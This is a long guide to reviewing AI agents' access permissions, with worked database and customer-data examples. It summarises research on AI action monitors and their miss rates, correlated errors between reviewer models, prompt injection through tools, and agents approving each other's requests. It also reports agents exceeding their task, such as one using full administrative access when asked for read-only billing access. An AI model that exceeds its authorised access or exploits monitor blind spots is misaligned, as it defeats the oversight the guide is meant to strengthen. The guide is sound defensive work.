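Some cells describe requests that don't involve the named kind of access, such as an agent that works only with invented data. The table includes them because a requester can often avoid a review by asking for one of these instead. For example, an agent that only drafts refunds still saves the support team some time, and the manager can have it today without waiting for a review.

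When a request falls into more than one cell, the strictest cell applies to the whole request. NIST rates systems the same way, with one high rating making the whole system high-impact. Suppose the shop's support manager wants an agent to pay refunds of up to 30 dollars, with a daily limit of 500 dollars, and to read customers' complete order files. The refunds alone would get an ordinary review, but the customer files need an independent one, so an independent reviewer looks at both together. Permissions should also be reviewed together because they can be more dangerous in combination than separately.

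The table also needs a rule for requests that nobody knows how to classify. Independent review is the safer default, since the uncertainty may well come from not knowing what the access can reach. A change that only removes access can go ahead at once, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. Restoring those permissions expands the agent's access again, so it should follow the table.

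### When an approved permission needs another review

A reviewer approves access for a particular agent doing a particular job. If either changes, the earlier approval may no longer justify the access, even if the credential stays the same. Four situations call for a new review.

**Small changes can add up to a large one.** The shop's agent might start with refunds of up to 30 dollars, then get a limit of 50, then 80, then permission to refund old orders as well. A colleague could find each step reasonable because it only slightly extends the last. The shop can catch this by comparing each request with the permissions that an independent reviewer last approved. If the combined change since then would have needed independent review as a single request, the new request gets that review.

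The six agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent that shows a first review isn't enough, because the danger can grow without anyone requesting a new permission. The organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took the actions.

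A regular review can catch problems that reviews of individual requests miss. NIST includes a review of user privileges in its moderate and high baselines. Another NIST control, CM-5(5), calls for organisations to limit privileges to change production systems and to re-evaluate them periodically. NIST's reason is that developers don't always know which business processes depend on a system. The organisation decides how often to review. A yearly review would leave a long gap for an agent that gains tools every week, so a sensible rule might require a review after a set period or a set number of changes, whichever comes first.

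**The purpose changes.** Suppose the shop starts using its address-correction agent to find and close inactive accounts. The agent may already have all the access it needs, so no one has to request more. NIST's account management rules cover a similar case for people by requiring the organisation to notify account managers when an individual's system use or need to know changes. The six agencies suggest comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts.

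An edit to an agent's instructions is often the only visible sign that its purpose has changed. Under the AWS tiers, a minor rewording of a prompt needs no human reviewer, but one short sentence can give an agent a different job. A prompt edit of any length should need a separate reviewer if it changes the agent's purpose. Each approval should therefore state that purpose in words that someone can later check, such as "correct addresses at the customer's request".

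**The model changes.** A new model can use the same permissions differently. It may use a tool the old model didn't, or follow a malicious instruction the old model would have rejected. It may also be safer. AWS puts every model change in Tier 3, and the six agencies advise retesting agents as models, tools and access change.

A full independent review for every model update would be expensive in an organisation with hundreds of agents, especially because vendors release models so often. It would be cheaper to rerun the automated tests after every update, and send an agent to an independent reviewer only if it holds a permission that originally required independent review. This works only if the organisation knows when the model changes. If a vendor can replace the model without changing the product name, the organisation needs to pin the version or get notice of the replacement.

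**Sub-agents can inherit access.** Some agents can start others to do part of a job, and operators can't always see this happening. The new agents may receive all of the first agent's access, as in Codex. The six agencies recommend limiting privileges to the sub-task and revoking them as soon as it ends. A stricter option in NIST's catalogue is a form of access control that can forbid any user or program from passing its privileges to another.

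If the original approval allowed delegation, a sub-agent that gets part of its parent's access for a shorter time needs no new review. A sub-agent does need one if it can reach something its parent can't, if it will keep running after the parent's task ends, or if it sends data to a different company's model. The number of sub-agents also matters, because ten working at once can take ten times as many actions. A reviewer who accepted the risk of 6,000 actions a month may then be responsible for 60,000. An original approval that limits the number of sub-agents would avoid this.

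### When a review is worth its cost

The decision table leaves many borderline cases, and reviewers' time is limited. A simple comparison of costs can help. An organisation should require a review when the loss it can expect the review to prevent is greater than the cost of holding it:

chance the request is faulty × share of faults the reviewer catches × loss from a fault > reviewer's cost + cost of delay

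Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of requests are faulty and that a reviewer catches half of the faults. Each review costs 550 dollars, of which 250 is for the reviewer's time and 300 is the cost of the delay to the business. On average, a review prevents 0.5% (0.01 × 0.5) of the loss a fault would cause, so it breaks even when that loss is 110,000 dollars (550 ÷ 0.005).

If the shop wants an agent to set prices across its whole catalogue, a bad grant might let the agent sell thousands of items below cost before anyone noticed, and lose the shop $400,000. A review costs $550 and would prevent an expected loss of $2,000 (0.005 × $400,000), so it is worth doing. If the agent would only edit product descriptions, restoring them after a mistake might take $5,000 worth of staff time. The review would then prevent an expected loss of only $25, so it would not be worth the cost.

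"Loss" here means the average loss from a faulty request that goes through, not the worst possible loss. If only one faulty pricing grant in ten led to the 400,000-dollar loss and the rest did no harm, the average would be 40,000 dollars and the review would no longer pay for itself. The loss should also include harm to customers and other outsiders, which a requester may be inclined to leave out.

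Estimates of the drawbacks of review can also be incomplete. Reviewers sometimes refuse good requests, and the business loses the work those agents would have done. The harm from delay also varies widely. During an outage, waiting a few hours could do more harm than the access might. Emergency access exists for such cases, and NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of delay before requiring two people for actions that protect public safety.

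The formula can also help choose between an ordinary and an independent review, but then it should include only the additional faults an independent reviewer would catch. If a colleague would catch 30% of faults and an independent reviewer 50%, the independent review adds 20 percentage points. If it also costs 550 dollars more, the break-even loss rises to 275,000 dollars. The pricing agent would still qualify for independent review, but by a smaller margin.

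The formula is unreliable when harm is irreversible. Suppose an agent's access could expose a clinic's patient records, and the clinic estimates the loss at 50 million dollars and the chance of a faulty request at one in a million. The expected loss that a review would prevent is again only 25 dollars, so by the formula the clinic should skip it. But an average is a good guide only for an organisation that can survive the bad outcome and go on to make many more such decisions. A 50-million-dollar loss could close the clinic. The exposure would also harm patients in a way that money cannot repair, since nobody can make the records secret again. The six agencies advise putting reversibility and containment of risk ahead of gains in efficiency, so the clinic should hold the review regardless of the formula's result.

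The one-in-a-million figure is also a guess. If the true chance were one in 10,000, the same review would prevent an expected loss of 2,500 dollars, enough to justify it under the formula. Even the 1% in the first example is hard to establish. A company that examined 100 requests and found no faults might conclude that its fault rate was well below 1%. But it would have about a 37% chance of finding none if the true rate were 1%, and about an 82% chance if it were 0.2%. The clean record is consistent with both rates, but they lead to opposite decisions about the pricing agent, because the break-even loss is 110,000 dollars at 1% and 550,000 dollars at 0.2%.

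An organisation can deal with this by trying the lowest and highest fault rates it finds believable. If those are 0.2% and 5%, the break-even loss is 550,000 dollars at the lower rate and 22,000 at the higher one. The 5,000-dollar case doesn't justify a review at either rate, while the 400,000-dollar case justifies one only at the higher rate. When the answer depends on the guess like this, most organisations would do better to hold the review and record its result, because an unnecessary review costs 550 dollars and a wrongly omitted one could cost 400,000. Over time, they could also use those records to replace their guesses with measured rates.

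## Choosing the reviewer

An independent reviewer did not request or build the change, does not answer to the requester and can refuse the change. A reviewer who meets these conditions could still approve a dangerous request because they don't understand it or have seen only what the requester chose to show them.

### Tests of independence

Five questions cover most of what can go wrong with a choice of reviewer:

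1. Did they request or build any part of the change? An engineer who wrote an agent's refund tool would be checking their own work if they reviewed its access to the payment system, even if someone else filed the request.
2. Do they answer to the requester? A contractor whose invoices the requester approves answers to the requester as much as a junior employee does.
3. Do they know enough to judge the request? They need to understand the permission settings and also what the affected system does for the business.
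4. Will they see evidence that the requester did not select? A request form might say "read-only access to orders", while the database server's own list of permissions shows that the account can also delete them.
5. Can they refuse without penalty? A reviewer whose bonus depends on the agent's launch date would lose money by refusing.

The last question rules out some people who pass the second. For example, the support manager's boss doesn't answer to the support manager, but may have promised the directors that the agent would be running by Friday.

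### Five candidates

The table applies the tests to five likely reviewers. A system owner is responsible for keeping a system working, and a data owner decides who may use a set of records. The entries describe typical cases, so an organisation should check them against the people it is considering.

| Candidate | Uninvolved in the change | Doesn't answer to the requester | Knowledge | Own evidence | Free to refuse |
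|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate | Often not | Not if the requester leads the team | Knows the agent and its task well | Often relies on the requester's account | Awkward, since they may need the same favour next week |
| System owner | Usually, unless they wanted the agent | Usually | Knows what a mistake would break | Can look up the account's real permissions | Usually, since they answer for outages |
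| Data owner | Usually | Usually | Knows whom a leak would harm, but may not understand technical settings | Often needs technical help | Usually |
| Security team | Yes, unless it built the agent | Yes | Knows attacks and credentials, but less about the business need | Can inspect settings and logs directly | Yes, if senior management supports it |
| Outside assessor | Yes | Yes, unless the requester controls the contract | Has seen many systems, but not this one | Only what the contract allows | May fear losing the next contract |

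A teammate who looks independent may have helped to build the work under review by telling the agent how to fix it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research by Duma and colleagues on pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by AI agents. The people who took part in reviewing them were often steering or supervising the agent rather than independently reviewing its code.

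The best default reviewer is the owner of whatever the access could damage, because that person bears some of the loss and usually knows what a mistake would do. If an agent would change live orders and read customer files, the system owner and the data owner should both have to approve the access.

The people who know the most about an agent are often the least independent reviewers. A teammate knows why the agent needs a certain permission, partly because they helped design it, but this also gives them a stake in the design. An outside assessor has no such stake, but may not know that a table called "temp_2" holds customers' bank details. Several people can therefore share the review. The teammate can explain the request, the security team can list what the credential gives access to, and the system owner can make the decision.

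### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faulty requests. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same fault 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But two engineers who learned the system from the same colleague may have the same blind spots. The general formula for the chance that both miss a fault is:

m² + ρm(1−m)

Here m is the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and 1 means the reviewers always miss the same faults. The first term, m², is the share of faults both would miss by coincidence. The second term adds the overlap from shared blind spots. It follows from the definition of correlation, which divides this extra overlap by its largest possible value, m(1−m).

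If m is 20%, that largest value is 16 percentage points (0.2 × 0.8). A correlation of 0.5 adds half of that, so both reviewers miss 12% of faults. Out of 1,000 faulty requests, one reviewer would let 200 through. An equally good second reviewer would cut that to 40 if their misses were unrelated, but only to 120 at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1, all 200 would get through.

The same arithmetic helps when choosing between a knowledgeable teammate and a less knowledgeable outsider. Suppose the first reviewer and the teammate each miss 20% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Together they miss 12%. If the outsider's misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, the outsider could miss up to 60% of faults before becoming the worse choice (0.2 × 0.6 = 12%). An independent outsider can therefore be the better choice despite knowing much less, as long as they can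 follow the request.

These miss rates and the 0.5 are illustrative. An organisation can try to lower the correlation between its reviewers' misses by having the second reviewer write down what access the task should need before reading what the requester asked for.

### AI reviewers already in use

Some coding agents already have an AI system as the second party, though it approves single actions, not standing permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in OpenAI's Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent decides whether it may do anything outside. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed this review and the reviewer approved 713 of them. In tests on invented cases where an agent exceeded its task, the reviewer refused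 90.3%. Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer because an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat approval as one more obstacle.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar reviewer, a classifier that allows or blocks an action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. This is a software version of the fourth test, since the agent cannot argue for its actions. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool output, the classifier did worse on tests of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised.

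The final version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) and several later studies bear on whether such reviewers make the same mistakes as the agents they check. A more basic problem is that a reviewer may not be able to tell what a command does from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command for clearing out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another it also deletes the source code, because the two projects define the command differently.

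The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox and records the files it changes, the credentials it reads and the network connections it attempts. A language model compares those effects with the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and restores the earlier state if it refuses.

On 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. Wu and colleagues built another 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for the existing systems, and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. Each system ran each task only once. Caper blocks outgoing network access during the trial because the sandbox can't undo anything that has already left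 it.

A reviewer of standing permissions can try the proposed credential on a copy of the system and record what it gives access to. This record would be much better evidence than a description of the credential, whether the reviewer is a person or a model.

### A check on the agent, not the requester

These systems mostly check whether an agent is doing what its user wants. A permission review also has to check whether the user should be able to give the agent that access. The Codex reviewer approves some risky actions because the user explicitly asked for them. *Ajar* (2026) reports that Claude Code's auto mode allowed every tested call when the instruction came from the user. Wu and colleagues also assume that the user's request is benign.

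As a partial exception, Anthropic lets organisations add "hard deny" rules that apply even when a user requests the action. A user can get around these rules by leaving auto mode, unless an administrator prevents it. An organisation could also build an AI reviewer that applies the organisation's access policy and gives no special weight to the requester's wishes, but the figures above don't measure how well such a reviewer would work.

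A reviewer also shouldn't be able to use the access it is reviewing. Chen and colleagues found that the AI reviewer in Codex's automatic mode was another party that could bring about 134 of their 599 outcomes alone.

### An AI reviewer compared with 1,053 people

The best argument for letting an AI system approve access is that people can be very poor at it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

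Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Both therefore missed the same 110 commands, so adding the testers would have lowered auto mode's miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The correlation between their misses was only about 0.09, but this is weak evidence of independence because the correlation can't go much above 0.14 when two miss rates are this far apart. Even an independent second reviewer would add little if it caught so few of the commands.

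Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own systems. The experiment also tested people interrupted in the middle of other work, when fatigue and habit matter, rather than a system owner examining one request with a list of what the credential can reach. Anthropic's usage data suggests that the kind of decision matters. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

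Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Different models can share the same mistakes

A reviewer model from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the agent. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to agree more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading both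 the agent and its reviewer could therefore reduce the number of mistakes while making the two models more likely to share those that remain.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a panel of models benefits from having more members. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If two AI reviewers had that correlation and each missed 20% of faulty requests, about 10% of faulty requests would get past both, compared with 4% if their misses were unrelated.

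Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of k reviewers is worth with the formula k ÷ (1 + (k−1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between reviewers. Nine models were worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, three models would be worth about 1.7, and adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

By the same measure, the human annotators' votes were worth 5.79. The comparison somewhat favours people, because a mistake most annotators shared would have counted as the "correct" answer.

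Other studies find the same problem, but its size varies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and the average correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.28 across different groups of judges. Changing the model family didn't eliminate the shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The forecasting figures measure the size and direction of errors, so they can't be used directly in the formula for missed faults.

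None of these studies tested permission reviews, and Kohli's panel included models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. The studies are good evidence against assuming that two models are independent, but an organisation can't use them to work out how correlated its own models are.

Many AI reviewers come from the same product as the agent whose work they review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests that received an AI review, of which only 45,269 had a review from a different product. Of the AI-reviewed pull requests written by GitHub's Copilot, 95.7% had a review from Copilot.

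### When agents approve each other's requests

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would let several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. When the stakes are high, they want human approval as well as the agents' agreement. This saves people's time for the most important decisions, but the agencies don't define the line between moderate and high stakes.

If agents can review permission requests, two agents can approve each other's. Agent A asks for a credential to edit live orders and agent B approves it. An hour later, B asks for access to customer files and A approves that. The log shows two separate parties each time, so a rule that only forbids self-approval would allow both approvals. If the two agents run the same model with the same instruction to keep work moving, B may approve whatever it would have requested in A's place. They may also read the same document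 containing a prompt injection. And if one engineer configured both agents, that engineer effectively controls both sides of the approval.

The agencies recognise part of this danger. They warn that a single compromised agent can exploit trust and consensus between agents, and they describe a hypothetical system in which agents accept another agent's invented output as true. The number of approving agents is therefore a poor measure of safety, though this doesn't make the agencies' advice on moderate stakes wrong. The reviewing agent should not be able to request access for itself, and someone outside the requester's team should control its instructions.

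The rule for combining votes matters too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. An organisation reviewing permissions can make better use of a lone dissenter by letting any reviewer stop a request, but this leads to more mistaken refusals. If three reviewers each wrongly refused 5% of good requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, about 14% of good requests would be refused. A veto also fails when every model makes the same mistake, as all nine of Kohli's models did on 51 of the 1,000 items.

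### What an AI reviewer may do

An AI reviewer is well suited to screening requests. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode, the AI reviewer, caught the mismatch, which a person who trusted the description "billing access" might have missed.

An AI reviewer can also explain a request, for instance by listing what a long permissions file would let the agent delete. The concerns it raises are more informative than its failure to raise any. *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), a second-hand account of research at the National University of Singapore, reports that 84% of the comments from AI code reviewers were useful, but that four reviewers together passed only 41.5% of the benchmark's tests. The reviewers often looked at issues the tests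 didn't cover. A permissions reviewer could similarly raise valid concerns and miss the most serious one.

An AI reviewer should be able to refuse a request, and the requester should be able to appeal to a person. A mistaken refusal usually causes some delay, but a dangerous permission approved by mistake can stay in force for months.

An AI reviewer's power to grant access should be much narrower. It can reasonably stand in for the colleague in an ordinary review, where mistakes are small and recoverable, if a person has set the limits and the access expires. A person should still decide on changes that need an independent review. The published tests don't show that an AI reviewer can judge whether the requester should have the access, and an organisation can't hold a model to account for getting it wrong. OpenAI's documentation says that *Auto-review* should complement sandbox design, monitoring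 and an organisation's own policies, not replace them.

There is a good case for relying more on AI review when there are too many decisions for people to review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) makes that case for code, which agents now produce faster than people can thoroughly check. The case is weaker for standing permissions, because one human decision can cover thousands of later actions. Where a person and a model both review a request, the person should record a view before reading the model's, to avoid repeating the model's mistakes.

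### Teams with no second qualified person

A company with only one engineer has no second engineer to check that person's requests. The six agencies recommend expanding agents' access in stages. They also recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with powerful access, and audits that combine human review with automated log analysis. They don't present these measures as substitutes for a second person. A small team can still adapt them, though each has gaps.

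An outside reviewer, such as a consultant or an engineer at a partner company, comes closest to an independent second reviewer. If the company's engineer misses 20% of faults and the outsider misses 40%, together they would miss only 8%, provided their misses are unrelated. The outsider lacks local knowledge, so they need direct access to the permission settings and someone to explain the business. The company's owner should hire the reviewer, because an engineer who can end the contract could discourage the reviewer from refusing a permission.

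Delayed activation means an approved permission takes effect only after a set time, perhaps on the next working day. The engineer can look at the request again with less pressure to finish, and the owner has time to object. The delay helps prevent hasty mistakes, but the same person is still likely to miss the same faults. If an engineer who misses 20% of faults checks twice, with a correlation of 0.8 between the checks, nearly 17% of faults will get past both.

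Narrower permissions limit the harm when nobody catches a fault. For example, an engineer might let an agent change the prices of 50 products for one day, instead of the whole catalogue for a year. Someone still needs to check that the settings are that narrow, because a misconfigured role could cover every product.

An outside accountant or security firm might compare the agent's permissions with the written requests every month to find access that nobody should have granted. But such an audit can't replace a decision made in advance, because the agent could use a faulty permission for weeks before anyone noticed, and an audit can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

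These arrangements work better together. For example, the engineer could give the agent access to 50 products for one day, starting tomorrow, and ask an outsider to check the settings next week. That may be enough for prices, which the company can correct, but not for patients' records. If the company can't find an outside reviewer before granting access to such records, the agent should work with invented data, and a person who already has access should handle the real records.

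## Reviewing production write access and sensitive data access

A reviewer has to work out what an agent could do with the requested access, which is often far more than the requester has in mind. Two requests from an online shop show how to do this. The engineering team asks for an administrator role so that an agent can apply database migrations, which are scripted changes to a database's structure or contents. The support team wants its agent to read customer records. The limits and figures are illustrative.

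### What a request should contain

The engineering team's first request is one sentence long: "Give the migration agent the administrator role on the production database server, so that migrations don't have to wait for an engineer." This explains why the team wants the access but gives the reviewer almost nothing to check. A usable request covers eight points:

1. The task, in words specific enough for someone to check later.
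2. The agent's identity, including the account it uses, the person who answers for it, and whether it acts for a user or on its own.
3. The exact resources and operations, such as "add columns to tables in the orders database".
4. The duration of the access.
5. The inputs the agent reads while it has the access.
6. The worst plausible outcome.
7. The plan for recovering from that outcome, and the date someone last tested it.
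8. The results of tests with the proposed access.

The task and the operations need separate entries because an action can stay within every technical limit and still fall outside the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent's limits may allow the vendor and the amount, but renewing would commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

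The identity an agent runs under affects how far its access reaches. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user, and should stay within that user's permissions, from agents triggered by a schedule, an event or another agent. According to AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick*, a guide to one of the company's AI assistants, an automated workflow signs in with a service-level credential and can reach anything that credential permits, regardless of who created the workflow. AWS says the review effort should go into approving the workflow, because nobody is watching when it runs.

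The entry for the worst outcome should describe the worst that the access allows, even if it has nothing to do with the task. The engineering team says that a migration might fail, but an administrator role would also let the agent delete every database on the server, including payroll. OpenAI calls this the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make another independent decision.

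### From request to decision

The owner of the database server reviews the request, starting by comparing the access the team requested with the access the task needs. Of the last 20 migrations, 14 added columns or indexes (structures that speed up searches), five changed values in existing rows and one deleted a column. All 20 affected the orders database. None created accounts, changed permissions or touched payroll, though an administrator could do all three.

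This extra access is easier to remove now than later. Microsoft's July 2026 advice on agent permissions describes teams that grant a broad owner or administrator role to start a pilot and never narrow it once the workflow works.

The reviewer next tries a narrower grant, but databases don't always offer a permission as narrow as the task. In PostgreSQL, for example, changing a table's structure normally requires owning the table, and an owner can also delete it. The shop gets around this with a small migration program that holds the owner's credential and offers the agent three named operations: add a column, add an index and update rows. The agent's credential works only with this program. A mistake in the program could expose the owner's full permissions, so a second engineer reviews its code.

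The team then rehearses the next migration, number 214, on a copy of the orders database with made-up names and addresses. The migration adds a "delivery region" column and fills it in for open orders. The first attempt fails because the agent must also record each finished migration in a log table, which it doesn't have permission to do. The reviewer adds this as a fourth permitted operation, and the second attempt succeeds. Starting with too little access shows which permissions the agent needs.

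For each migration, the program accepts a separate credential that expires after 30 minutes. With 20 migrations a month, credentials are valid for at most 10 hours a month, compared with 720 hours for a permanent one. This makes a stolen credential much less useful, but it doesn't prevent mistakes during those 30 minutes, since an agent can delete a table in seconds.

A temporary credential also does little to limit an agent that has broader access without it. On AWS's service for hosting agents, an agent's execution role applies to everything the agent does. The agent can obtain temporary credentials with tighter limits for a particular job, but if its execution role is an administrator role, it can do the same things without them. The execution role should therefore allow little beyond requesting the temporary credential.

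The rehearsal changed 41,800 rows, so the reviewer sets a limit of 45,000 for migration 214. The program makes the changes in a transaction, a group of changes that the database either completes or cancels as a whole. If the agent forgot to restrict the update to open orders, the update would apply to all 2.3 million orders, and the program would cancel the transaction on reaching the limit. The limit has to cover the whole migration, because an agent with a limit of 45,000 rows per command could send 50 commands. The limit wouldn't catch wrong values written to 41,800 rows, so the shop also needs a way to restore the right ones.

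The team's recovery plan is "nightly backups", and the reviewer asks them to restore one on a spare server. The restore works but takes three hours and returns the database to its state at 2 a.m. If a migration went wrong at 2 p.m., the shop would lose 12 hours of orders, or 3,600 at its usual 300 an hour. The team changes the plan so that the program backs up the affected table just before each migration. If the migration goes wrong, an engineer will restore the damaged rows from that backup and leave newer orders alone. In a trial, this takes 20 minutes. The agent has no access to the backups, because a mistake that affected both the data and the backups could leave nothing to restore.

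Microsoft also recommends practising how to shut an agent off. The practice should test both stopping the agent and revoking its credential. OpenAI explains that stopping an agent may leave its credential valid, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

Finally, the reviewer refuses the request, narrows it, or approves it with an expiry date. Refusal makes sense if nobody can explain how to recover from a mistake, or if a test copy would be enough for the task. Here the reviewer refuses the administrator role and approves the narrower access for 90 days. During that time, the agent can get a new credential for each migration, and afterward the team has to ask again. Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents* likewise recommends granting permissions in packages with approval and an expiry date. Software has to enforce the date, since a calendar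 reminder is easy to ignore.

### The migration request before and after

| Entry | As submitted | As approved |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Run migrations" | Apply migrations to the orders database after a second engineer has reviewed them |
| Agent identity | The team's shared deployment account | The agent's own account, with the head of the orders team answerable for it; runs without a user present |
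| Resources and operations | Administrator role on the whole server | Add a column, add an index, update rows and record a finished migration, in the orders database only; row limit based on each rehearsal (45,000 for migration 214); no deletion without separate approval |
| Duration | Permanent | 90 days, with a 30-minute credential for each migration |
| Inputs | Not stated | Reviewed migration files, row counts and error codes |
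| Worst plausible outcome | "A migration fails" | Wrong values in up to 45,000 orders, or customers unable to order while a change locks the table |
| Recovery plan | "Nightly backups" | A fresh backup before each migration; restoring damaged rows took 20 minutes in a trial |
| Test results | None | Migration 214 worked on a copy; attempts to delete a table, open payroll and exceed the row limit all failed |

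The last entry includes attempts that should fail, because a successful migration says nothing about the limits.

The approved version is more work for the team, which has to maintain the migration program, rehearse each migration and renew the approval every 90 days. But most migrations no longer wait for an engineer to run them, which was the reason for the request. Software still has to ensure that the settings in effect match those the reviewer approved.

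### When nobody answers

A reviewer might be ill, on holiday or too busy to respond. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends setting a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. When an agent requests new access, the safe default is to leave its existing access unchanged. The shop might pass an unanswered request to a backup reviewer after four working hours and close it after two working days. It should record the closed request as "no answer", because a rise in unanswered requests would show that it has too few reviewers.

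Renewals are harder because the same default takes access away from an agent that people rely on. The shop can reduce this problem by requesting renewals two weeks before they are due. It also has to make sure a credential doesn't expire during a migration. The migration program can compare the time left on the credential with how long the rehearsal took, and stop before starting the migration if there is too little.

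A single action waiting for approval can also block other work. If an agent locks the orders table and then waits for permission to delete a column, customers could be unable to order. The agent should request approval before taking the lock and, once approved, check that the data still matches the request. In an outage, the team can use emergency access instead of waiting.

### Microsoft on roles and AWS on requests

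Microsoft's July 2026 advice is mainly about what a permission should contain. It recommends building roles around the smallest meaningful pieces of work, such as "Create a draft ticket". If an agent both investigates and fixes problems, it should have separate roles or tools for reading and writing. Deleting data, exporting it and changing privileges should require "step-up" approval, which is an extra approval for more dangerous actions. Between such tasks, the agent should return to its minimal role.

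Microsoft gives a common example of what goes wrong without this separation. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job seems to involve only reading. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, the team grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role.

AWS recommends that a request to approve an agent's action include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the execution history (a record of what the agent has done so far). AWS reserves this approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. Medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is kept informed, and low-risk actions that can be undone need no one's attention.

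The shop uses both kinds of advice when migration 221 is due to delete an old "region code" column. The approved role doesn't let the agent delete anything, so it has to send a separate request. The action is to delete the column from all 2.3 million orders. The agent's reasoning is that nothing uses the column any more, and its impact assessment is that no other system will be affected. But the execution history shows that the agent searched only the code for the shop's website. The reviewer asks the accounting team, finds that a monthly tax report still uses the column, and refuses the request until the team has changed the report.

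Without the history, the reviewer might have believed the agent's reasoning, which is useful mainly as a list of claims to check.

Organisations should use Microsoft's advice to narrow access and AWS's to inform the people who approve the remaining requests, because each covers a problem that the other leaves open. A request can include all four of AWS's elements and still be for an administrator role, as long as it describes that role accurately. Separating reading from writing, as Microsoft advises, doesn't stop a team from approving a bad deletion when the approver sees only the words "delete column".

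Reviewers also need more than AWS's four elements when the request is for standing access. A new agent has no execution history, so reviewers have to use test results instead, and the list doesn't include an expiry date or a recovery plan. Neither company gives figures for how much harm its advice prevents.

### A support agent that asks to read customer records

The support team asks for "read-only access to the customer database" so that its agent can answer questions about orders. With that access, the agent can't damage the records, but it can disclose them, and nobody can undo a disclosure. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the record and might disclose it another way.

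The data owner decides on this request, and a security engineer checks the settings. The engineer can report that the agent could read 34 fields for each of 200,000 customers. The data owner knows which fields could hurt someone if they leaked, and what the shop has told customers about how it uses their data.

The data owner looks through 500 recent support conversations and finds that nine out of ten needed only the customer's first name, order number, items, order status, delivery date or delivery town. The agent gets those six fields, and staff handle the remaining questions. The data owner leaves out the staff notes because they are free text and could contain anything, including an illness that a customer mentioned when returning something.

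The agent also needs a row-level limit, so that it sees only the records of the customer it is talking to. The lookup tool takes the customer number from the customer's sign-in, and the model can't change it. If the model supplied the number, a customer might get a stranger's details by asking about another account. Microsoft's *Least privilege AI agents* (2026) raises the same concern about an agent that reports on customers' share portfolios. A cap on the number of records would be weaker, because an agent that may read any 100 records a day can read 3,000 in a month.

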